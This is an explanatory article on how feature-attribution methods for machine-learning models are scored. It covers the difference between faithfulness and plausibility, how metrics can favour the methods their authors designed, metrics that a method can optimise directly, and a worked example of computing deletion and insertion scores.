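# How new feature-attribution methods are scored, and what is wrong with the scores

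## What feature attributions are and why they are hard to score

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each part of a machine-learning model's input, representing how much that part contributed to one particular output. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. In most methods, a positive number means the feature raised the output and a negative number means the feature lowered it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a formal definition. For a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of any signal, and for images it is often plain black.

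In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions included "cow". They computed an attribution for "cow" and drew it over the photograph as a heat map. The high values were on the one black sheep. They suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, trained a network to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, then attributed its predictions to individual words. The words "how many" led the network to predict that a question calls for a number, as they should. But in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley played more minutes than a rival, the attribution showed the network using the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which a test of accuracy alone could easily miss.

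### How the methods compute an attribution

The gradient is among the oldest attributions and the quickest to compute. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's own value. The argument for using it is that in a linear model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the sum. But *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black has the value 0, the product is zero at every black pixel, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

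Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. If a model's output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. x therefore gets no credit, although it is the only reason the output is not 0. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradients at small steps along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the distance the feature moved. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

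SmoothGrad deals with a different defect, the speckle in raw gradient maps. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that much of the speckle comes from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the derivative. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

Other methods need no gradients and only run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output falls. RISE covers random parts of the image all at once. Petsiuk and colleagues ran ResNet50 on 8,000 randomly masked copies of each image. A pixel's attribution is roughly the average class score over the copies that leave it visible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random words or image patches,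 collects the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, counting the copies closest to the original most. The linear model's weights are the attribution.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. That credit depends on which features were added earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the average prediction, which is the expected output when no feature is known. The credits then add up to the difference between that average and the actual prediction. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so for most models SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of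 subsets.

The last two methods use the network's internal layers. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a technique of the same name for image networks. It weights the activations of the final convolutional layer, which still keeps a rough spatial grid, by the gradients that flow into that layer, and so produces a coarse map of the important regions. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next, and so on down to the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the procedure to words and states its central rule, that the shares in every layer must add up to the same total.

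### Why there is no answer key

Feature-attribution methods often contradict one another, so someone has to decide which to believe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

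An image classifier is easy to score because one can compare its labels with labels people have supplied. Attributions have no such labels, because an attribution is supposed to reveal what the model relied on, and people who already knew that would not need it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that people can neither judge whether an explanation matches the model nor write correct explanations for a metric to use.

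Subject-matter knowledge does not supply the missing ground truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two things that are both treated as ground truth: the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model's prediction. An attribution should identify the second kind, which experts' knowledge of the world does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier for which the two differed, using 20 photographs of wolves and huskies chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. A correct attribution for this classifier has to highlight the snow, but a zoologist judging by the animals' features would mark it wrong.

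Looking for attributions that seem mistaken does not help much either. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of the altered images used in the test. They instead derived integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution ought to have.

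Axioms rule out some attribution methods, but those that remain can disagree even on a simple model. For example, f = min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from baseline to input and so sets the output. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because whichever feature is added second raises the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, admit that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

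The choice of baseline matters as much. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. Against (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. Each result is correct for its baseline, so "the correct attribution" has no meaning until someone chooses a baseline and a rule for sharing credit.

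Researchers can test an attribution method on models or data built so that the correct attributions are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one product review, then counted how many of those features LIME found. On average, it found more than 90 per cent. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a method for tabular data, uses synthetic data sets in which the correct attribution of every row can be calculated. Such tests are useful because a method that fails them has little claim to trust on harder models, but passing them is weaker evidence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a warning by Yang and Kim that results on data with known answers do not necessarily carry over to real data.

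### Faithfulness and plausibility

Early researchers had no correct attributions to compare against, so they mostly judged a map by whether it looked right to them. Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. In a picture of a monkey and a spoon, they wanted the map for "monkey" to highlight the monkey.

Jacovi and Goldberg call that quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. An attribution can have either without the other.

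Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a car on a road. A common way to score an attribution was to compare it with a box that a person had drawn around the object. If the classifier relies on the road to label the picture "car", an attribution that highlights the road is faithful but scores poorly, because the road lies outside the box. An attribution that highlights only the car would score better but misrepresent what the classifier relied on. Petsiuk and colleagues still published a box-based score for their own method, but cautioned that a good result might not reflect what causes the network's decisions.

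Helping users does not prove that an attribution method is faithful either. The Grad-CAM paper found that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, which is a real benefit. But Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights were random.

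The confusion can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may leave her worse off than no explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), on language models' explanations of their own answers, makes the same point with a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment.

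An explanation can't be expected to be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the model and so loses information. A critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want measures of degree, which would let a user say that a method is faithful enough for a given model and task. A numerical score seems suited to this, provided that it measures faithfulness.

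### What the metrics test instead

There is no known correct attribution to compare against, so the metrics test measurable consequences instead. If an attribution is right about a model, it should indicate how the output changes when the input changes. Removal scores remove or keep features in the order the attribution ranks them, and measure the change in the output. A second family checks whether the attribution values predict the size of the changes in output. Stability scores change the input slightly and measure how much the attribution changes.

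Jacovi and Goldberg say that removal tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. Stability tests assume that a model reasons in similar ways on similar inputs when its outputs are also similar. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual stability tests largely ignore differences in the outputs. They call for a metric that exposes faults in the attribution method rather than in the network.

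A network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels cannot accept one with pixels missing, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else. This replacement is also a baseline, so a metric needs a baseline just as integrated gradients does. It might be black, grey, a blur or noise, and it can introduce false evidence. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a picture is revealed piece by piece on a plain canvas, and the classifier may output "balloon" if the visible region happens to be oval.

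The altered image may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is one example. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to removal scores in 2017, pointing out that the output may drop simply because the network was never trained on anything like the damaged picture. Tables have the same problem. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, two columns always hold the same value, so changing only one of them produces a row that never occurs, and nothing in training determined what the model does with it. A steep fall in the output could therefore mean that the attribution found the right features, or only that the altered input was unlike the training data.

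### Who relies on the scores

Clinicians see attributions as heat maps over medical images. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used layer-wise relevance propagation to mark which pixels of a tissue image counted for or against a classification. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and expected retina specialists to consult the maps in borderline cases. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explanations as a way to justify their decisions. Few clinicians will ever compute a faithfulness score, so they depend on whoever chose the method.

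Sarpong and Commey list debugging, scientific discovery and regulatory compliance among the uses of attributions. An auditor who accepts a heat map or a ranking as evidence of what a model relied on needs some reason to trust the method that produced it, and a published score is the easiest reason to find. Software toolkits let developers run several scoring metrics on one model, but they also reproduce any flaws in those metrics.

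Papers that propose new methods use the scores most directly, as the argument for adopting the method. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE and the deletion score in the same paper. On ResNet50, they reported a deletion score of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. *AGOP-IxG* also presents its method together with a new benchmark, and on every synthetic data set in that benchmark, the method puts the least weight on features that are pure noise.

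## Check whether the metric rewards what the method was built to do

Many common metrics, like the deletion score, came from researchers who also had an attribution method of their own. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced region perturbation, which replaces the top-ranked regions of an image with noise and measures the fall in the output. All five authors had also worked on layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that scored best. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) revised Grad-CAM and introduced three measures for comparing the two. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) presented networks that produce an attribution along with each prediction, and proposed tests of faithfulness and stability. *On the (In)fidelity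 and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed two metrics and then derived attributions that minimise one of them.

Some evaluations, however, come from groups that were not promoting an attribution method. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for text models, and *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a combined score for Grad-CAM-type heat maps.

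| Metric | What earns a good score | Introduced by | Their own method | Result they reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | The output falls steeply as noise replaces the top-ranked regions | Samek and colleagues | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Best on all three image collections |
| Average drop | The output falls little when the model sees only what the map highlights | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Grad-CAM++ | 36.8% on ImageNet, against 46.6% for Grad-CAM |
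| Deletion and insertion | The output falls fast as top-ranked pixels go, and rises fast as they appear | Petsiuk and colleagues | RISE | Best on both, on two networks; insertion on ResNet50 was 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME |
| Faithfulness and stability | Attributions match the effect of removing features, and change little between similar inputs | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Self-explaining networks | Far more stable than every comparison method |
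| Infidelity and max-sensitivity | Attributions predict changes in output, and change little near the input | Yeh and colleagues | "Noisy baseline" and "square removal" attributions | Lowest infidelity throughout (2.27 on CIFAR-10, against 5.78 for SHAP); mixed on max-sensitivity |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The output falls without the top-ranked words, and holds up with only those words | DeYoung and colleagues | None | LIME most comprehensive on six of seven data sets |
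| Average DCC | A small, consistent map that keeps the output high | Poppi and colleagues | None | Score-CAM best on four of six networks |

### Why authors write their own tests

Developers of attribution methods wrote their own metrics mostly because nobody else had written a suitable one. In 2015, Samek and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously raised the question of how to judge a heat map objectively. The paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation contained a small test that flipped pixels in binary images, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs.

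The tests available at the time measured agreement with people, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues call their metrics a key contribution of the paper. Comparing a map with hand-drawn boxes takes a great deal of labour and can give a low score to a faithful map, as in the example of the car on the road. Chattopadhyay and colleagues justified average drop in the same way.

Besides convenience, researchers have another reason to test a method on what it was built to do. A new method usually starts from a new idea of what importance is, and that idea suggests a test. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should have similar attributions. They built that property into training, so it made sense to measure it afterwards.

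A metric's definition of relevance can settle much of the result before anyone runs an experiment. Samek and colleagues counted a region as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the class score, so they filled it with random values. A gradient instead measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels. The researchers acknowledged that gradient maps target "a slightly different problem", but still scored them by replacing regions. On one collection of photographs, the gradient maps did worse than a random ordering, which the researchers attributed to the classifier having been trained on a different collection.

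They also denied that region perturbation artificially favours layer-wise relevance propagation. The test assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by relevance, whereas the method is built on a separate principle, that relevance adds up to the same total in every layer. They did not tune the method's settings, and they used classifiers that other researchers had trained. This defence is reasonable, because layer-wise relevance propagation never alters the image, as the test does. The comparison is weaker, because it included only two other methods and a random ordering.

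### When the method and the metric do the same thing

The most useful check is to write down the operation the method performs, then the operation the metric performs, and compare them.

For RISE the two are close. Its attribution for a pixel λ in an image I is

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

where f is the class probability, M is a random mask, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E is the average over the masks that leave λ visible. Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask from a 7-by-7 grid whose cells were on or off with equal probability, so a typical masked image is about half dark. Deletion also darkens pixels, in the order the map gives, and records the same class probability. RISE has therefore already sampled the model's behaviour on images rather like the ones deletion will produce. Grad-CAM has seen only the intact photograph.

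Masking images does not guarantee a good score on these metrics, though. Petsiuk and colleagues also tested occlusion, which masks images with a sliding window of 64 by 64 pixels. On ResNet50 it came last on both metrics, with 0.142 for deletion and 0.662 for insertion, behind Grad-CAM's 0.123 and 0.677. One plausible reason is that deletion removes many regions together, and RISE, unlike a sliding window, samples such combinations.

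RISE's lead was less general on the pointing game, a metric developed by others that counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. RISE won on the VGG16 network. On ResNet50 it lost to CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, scoring 88.9 per cent to CAM's 90.6 on one data set and 55.6 to CAM's 58.4 on another. The pointing game measures plausibility, so those losses are weak evidence about faithfulness, but they show that RISE's wins depended partly on the choice of test.

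A metric borrowed from earlier work can fit a method as closely as one invented for it. *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) adapted RISE to time series by using masks of several densities and patch sizes, and scored the result with deletion and insertion, which were already well-known tests. Across 17 data sets, TimeREISE had the best average on both, and methods that perturb the input generally ranked above those that use gradients. Some methods, such as Ra-NEM, even train on the insertion curve itself.

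A score can mislead when it uses the same operation as the method it tests. Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed input marginalisation, which measures how much a word matters to a text classifier. BERT, a language model, replaces the word with likely alternatives, and the method records how the classifier's output changes. Their evidence that it worked was a deletion score that also used BERT to replace words. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and Mai (2021) argue that this score is biased towards the method. They ran six metrics on three data sets and found no evidence that input marginalisation beats leave-one-out, which deletes the word instead of replacing it. One reason is that BERT tends to restore a word that is highly predictable from its neighbours. The output then hardly changes, and the word gets an attribution near zero, however heavily the classifier relied on it. A score that replaces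 words in the same way is unlikely to reveal this error. Pham and colleagues also found the bias in insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

A self-explaining network outputs a sum of terms θᵢ(x)h(x)ᵢ, where h(x)ᵢ is a feature and the coefficient θᵢ(x) is its attribution. Training penalizes coefficients that vary much between nearby inputs, and the stability metric measures how much they vary. LIME, SHAP and the other comparison methods were not trained this way. In the faithfulness test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove a feature from their own model by setting its coefficient to zero, which lowers the sum by exactly that feature's term. They present this as an advantage because it avoids painting pixels black, and it is one for judging their model. But it makes the comparison with other methods unfair, because for the self-explaining network the test comes close to comparing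 the attribution with itself.

### Average drop and the map that explains nothing

*Grad-CAM++* is a useful example because other researchers later reran its comparison with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM often marks only part of an object, or only one of several dogs in a picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed their version to cover the whole object and every instance of it. To calculate average drop, researchers multiply the photograph by the map, show the model the result, and record the percentage by which its confidence falls. If confidence goes from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50 per cent; a rise counts as zero. A map that covers more of the picture leaves more for the model to see, so the metric favours the wider coverage that Grad-CAM++ was designed to produce.

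Grad-CAM++ did not beat Grad-CAM on every measure. On the Pascal VOC images, confidence rose in 21.4 per cent of pictures for Grad-CAM and 19.0 per cent for Grad-CAM++ (higher is better). The Grad-CAM++ paper still described the experiment as further support for its method's superiority.

Poppi and colleagues showed that a map can score well on average drop while carrying no information about the model. Their map, Fake-CAM, is fully bright everywhere except for one pixel in the top-left corner. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the VGG-16 network, its average drop was 0.15 per cent, compared with 26.13 per cent for the best genuine method. Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks they tried.

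Score-CAM had the lowest average drop of any genuine method on every network, and it shares an operation with that metric. It weights each of the network's activation maps by multiplying the photograph by that map and measuring the model's confidence. Average drop also multiplies the photograph by a map, in this case the finished one, and measures the model's confidence.

The same experiments suggest that Grad-CAM++ was still an improvement on Grad-CAM. Some of its advantage in average drop (12.8 against 33.0 on ResNet-50) probably comes simply from brighter maps, since their total brightness on that network was 44 per cent of the maximum, against 22 for Grad-CAM. But Poppi and colleagues also computed deletion, which uses only the order of the pixels, so a map gains nothing from being brighter overall. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on deletion on all six networks. On VGG-16, for example, it scored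 8.8 against 11.1, while Fake-CAM did far worse than both at 32.9. Grad-CAM++ also beat Grad-CAM on insertion on every network, though the VGG-16 insertion figures deserve less weight, since Fake-CAM scored 35.7 there and Grad-CAM only 19.6. The original claim therefore holds up on a test that its authors did not devise, which is much better evidence for it than average drop was.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a replacement, average DCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities: how little the map changes when the method runs again on the highlighted part of the image, how much of the image the map leaves dark, and how well the network's confidence holds up. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any one of its parts is, so Fake-CAM, which leaves almost nothing dark, scores 0.01 out of 100. This score follows from the formula, so it doesn't independently prove that the metric is sound. Under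 average DCC, Grad-CAM overtakes Grad-CAM++ on three of the six networks, though only narrowly on one of them. Which of the two scores higher depends partly on whether the metric rewards or penalizes fuller maps.

A metric can also favor one kind of method when its designers have no method of their own to promote. DeYoung and colleagues said that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were not necessarily the best metrics, and called their leaderboard a "results board" because they did not want to privilege any one measure. They compared attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each word counts), simple gradients and LIME. On e-SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, LIME scored 0.437 on comprehensiveness, gradients 0.180, attention 0.105 and random scores 0.081. LIME is also the only one of the three that works by deleting words, which is how comprehensiveness is measured.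 LIME may have scored highest because it is the most faithful or because it works in a similar way to the metric, and the scores alone can't show which.

### Optimising the metric directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take this line of thought to its limit. A typical faithfulness metric m needs the model f, the input x and the attribution e, and nothing else. An attribution method has access to the model and the input already. It can therefore work out its own score before it answers, and search for an attribution e* with

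m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible e.

Some researchers call a metric solvable if an attribution method can compute its own score and adjust its explanation to raise it. Classification accuracy isn't solvable in this sense, because a classifier doesn't have the correct label when it makes a prediction, so it can't use its score to change the prediction.

Occlusion is guaranteed the top score on two published metrics, at least when there are only two classes. It removes one word at a time and takes the fall in the output as that word's attribution. The first metric tests whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. With two classes, if removing some single word changes the prediction, then removing the word that causes the largest fall does too, and occlusion always ranks that word first. With more classes, this guarantee can fail, because a smaller fall can change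 the prediction if all the lost probability goes to one rival class. The second metric removes each word on its own and computes the rank correlation between the falls and the attributions. Occlusion's attributions are those falls, so its correlation is exactly 1.

If such a metric measures the quality of an attribution, it is unclear why anyone should use a method other than the one that maximises it. One answer is that the metric is flawed. Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", in which removing any one of the three adjectives changes nothing because the other two still express a positive verdict. But that answer also undermines the papers that report the metric.

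Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this particular flaw, since they remove or keep many words together. For a sentence of L words, Zhou and Shah define comprehensiveness as

κ = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ], with l running from 0 to L.

Sufficiency is the same average, but computed by keeping only the top l words instead of removing them, and lower is better. Both scores depend only on how the words are ranked, so in principle one could try every ranking. The sentences in the experiment average 19 words, and 19 words can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion ways.

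They instead used a beam search to find word rankings with a high score for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned to label sentences from SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative. The search starts with an empty ranking and tries each word in first place. It keeps the 100 best candidates, tries every remaining word in second place for each of them, and keeps the best 100 again, continuing until the ranking is complete. Unfinished rankings can be compared because the metric is a sum of steps, so each one already has a partial score.

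The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best existing method. It took 4.4 seconds per sentence, while LIME took 4.75. A version that kept only one candidate at each step still scored 0.717 in under 0.4 seconds. Longer inputs take longer because the number of rankings to try grows with the square of the length. With one candidate, there are 190 rankings for 19 words and about 500,000 for 1,000 words. For long paragraphs, Zhou and Shah's software can rank whole sentences instead of words.

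Searching for the best score is useful even if the search is not adopted as a method, because it gives the metric an approximate ceiling. Random rankings scored 0.218 in this experiment, so LIME had already covered 89 per cent of the distance between chance and the best ranking found. On such a scale, a new method that improves on LIME by 0.02 is less impressive than a table of raw scores would suggest.

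### Is optimising a metric cheating?

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. A search might score well because of quirks in the formula and do badly on closely related metrics. It might score well because of quirks in the model, by ranking a word first because removing it matters in one odd fragment of the sentence. Or it might fail to find the words the model uses. Zhou and Shah tested all three possibilities, and their results are the main reply to the objection.

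For the last of them, they planted the answers. They randomized the labels so that the original text was useless for prediction, then altered the text to reveal the new label by adding a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", adding a whole sentence, or swapping common words (always "a" for one label and "the" for the other). A model that does well on such data must be using the alterations. The planted-answer rows below give the share of the altered words that each method placed at the top of its ranking. "One class" means they altered only the texts with one of the two labels.

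| Test | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.740 | 0.682 | 0.612 | 0.509 | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.212 |
| Class changes when the top word goes (higher) | 25.0% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words removed before the class changes (lower) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
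| Rank correlation with single-word falls (higher) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Planted word, both classes (higher) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Planted sentence, both classes (higher) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Planted sentence, one class (higher) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Swapped words, both classes (higher) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Swapped words, one class (higher) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

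The search clearly did not ruin the attributions. Its rankings scored near the top on almost every test, and a ranking that only exploited the formula should have scored badly on the planted answers. On a fourth related metric, which adds words back from least to most important and checks that the output rises steadily, random rankings beat every method. Zhou and Shah traced this to a fault in the metric. Words that count against the prediction are added first, so a correct ranking makes the output fall before it rises, and a random order gives a smoother rise.

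To see whether the search was exploiting the model, they added random noise to the rankings. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods, but it still had the best comprehensiveness even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places. They conclude that the search overfits the model slightly at most.

Still, even a method that is good in general does best where the test resembles its target. Outside its target, the search came first without a tie in two rows of the table. One counts the words removed before the class changes, which uses the same removal sequence as comprehensiveness. The other checks whether the method finds a sentence planted in one class only. Zhou and Shah explain that in this second test, removing the planted sentence turns the text into an example of the other class, so the words that most change the output are exactly the planted ones.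 When both classes carry an added sentence, removing it produces a text that belongs to neither, and the search falls behind LIME.

In the experiment, optimising comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave respectable attributions for one sentiment classifier on short sentences. This result doesn't justify treating a high score as proof of faithfulness. The search also only ranks the words, so it can't show whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

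### Turning any method into a metric

Just as every metric defines a best method, every attribution method d defines a metric on which it gets a perfect score. One such metric is m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖, the negative distance between the attribution under test and the one that d produces. Zhou and Shah call this the duality of definition and evaluation. Using distance to LIME's attributions as evidence for LIME would be circular. They argue that ordinary faithfulness metrics differ from this mostly by habit, since researchers happen to use some notions of importance as definitions and others as tests.

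Yeh and colleagues' infidelity metric depends on which perturbations the tester chooses, and different choices make different methods optimal. They wrote that their own attributions had the lowest infidelity "as expected", because those attributions explicitly optimise it. When they switched to the perturbations that underlie SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They also pointed out that a constant map, which is useless because it ignores the input, gets the best possible score on their other metric, max-sensitivity. On ImageNet, their square-removal attribution had the worst max-sensitivity of the seven methods compared. They published that result beside the favourable ones, which makes the paper easier to trust than one that shows only favourable results.

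It is harder to design a method to score well on a test that uses information the method did not have, such as planted answers. Zhou and Shah would prefer what they call demonstrable utility, a measurable gain in a task people want attributions for, such as spotting that a model relies on a spurious cue.

Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the attribution that minimises infidelity, 53 per cent with integrated gradients and 47 per cent with plain gradients. The last two figures are about what guessing would give. The result favours the metric, but the perturbations used to compute the winning attribution covered either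 the left or the right half of the image, so that method only had to choose between the same two answers as the people. The gradient methods did not use this division.

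## Compute a removal score: deletion, insertion and related measures

A removal score needs only a model, an input and an attribution. For a small input, anyone can work it out by hand:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record its output for the class that the attribution explains.
3. Replace the top-ranked feature, or the top few, with a baseline value such as black, and record the output again.
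4. Continue down the ranking without restoring anything, until no features are left or until a stopping point chosen in advance.
5. Reduce the recorded outputs to one number, usually an area or an average.

In region perturbation, Samek and colleagues worked with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each about 0.16 per cent of the image. They replaced the top-ranked patch with random values, then the next, and stopped after 100 patches, when 15.7 per cent of the image was gone. They repeated each run ten times to even out the luck of the random values. Write y₀ for the output on the intact image and yₖ for the output after k steps. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve or AOPC, is the average fall:

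AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ (y₀ − yₖ), with k running from 0 to L.

They then averaged this over 5,040 images. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so higher is better.

Deletion uses the area under the same kind of curve, so lower is better. Petsiuk and colleagues set a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step until the whole image was black, and plotted the class probability against the fraction removed. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy and restored the original pixels, top-ranked first. Higher is better for insertion, because a large area means a few pixels were enough to bring the prediction back.

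Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the removal scores most often used for text. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write both as an AOPC. Sufficiency then differs from comprehensiveness only in that the lowest-ranked words are removed first. This matches the usual description of sufficiency as keeping only the top words, because removing the bottom 15 of 20 words leaves the top five.

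### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with four features gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. Map A ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them in the opposite order. Removing the features one at a time gives these outputs:

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion area (lower is better) | Mean drop (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.319 | 0.55 |
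| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.519 | 0.39 |

The trapezoid rule joins the points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so map A's deletion area is

¼ × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) = 0.319.

To compute the mean drop, each output is subtracted from 0.9. Map A's drops are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, which average 0.55. Map A scores better on both measures.

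Edin and colleagues leave out the initial zero and divide by the number of features, which gives 0.69 and 0.49 for the same mean drops. Both versions are called AOPC, so two papers can report different numbers for identical curves.

The table also gives the insertion scores if insertion starts from the same baseline that deletion ends with. Map A inserts feature 1 first, which produces the same input as the third step of map B's deletion run, where only feature 1 is left and the output is 0.2. Map A's insertion curve is therefore map B's row read backwards, and the area under it is 0.519. Map B's insertion area is 0.319. Similarly, map A has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.39, while map B has a comprehensiveness of 0.39 and a sufficiency of 0.55.

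Deletion and insertion test a map on different inputs, except at the two ends of the curve. For map A, deletion runs the model on features {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4} and {4}, while insertion runs it on {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. The two scores can therefore disagree about which map is better.

### Settings that change the result

The step size determines how fine a difference the score can detect. If each step in the example removes two features, the deletion areas hardly change, to 0.338 and 0.538, but a map that swaps features 1 and 2 would now get the same score as map A.

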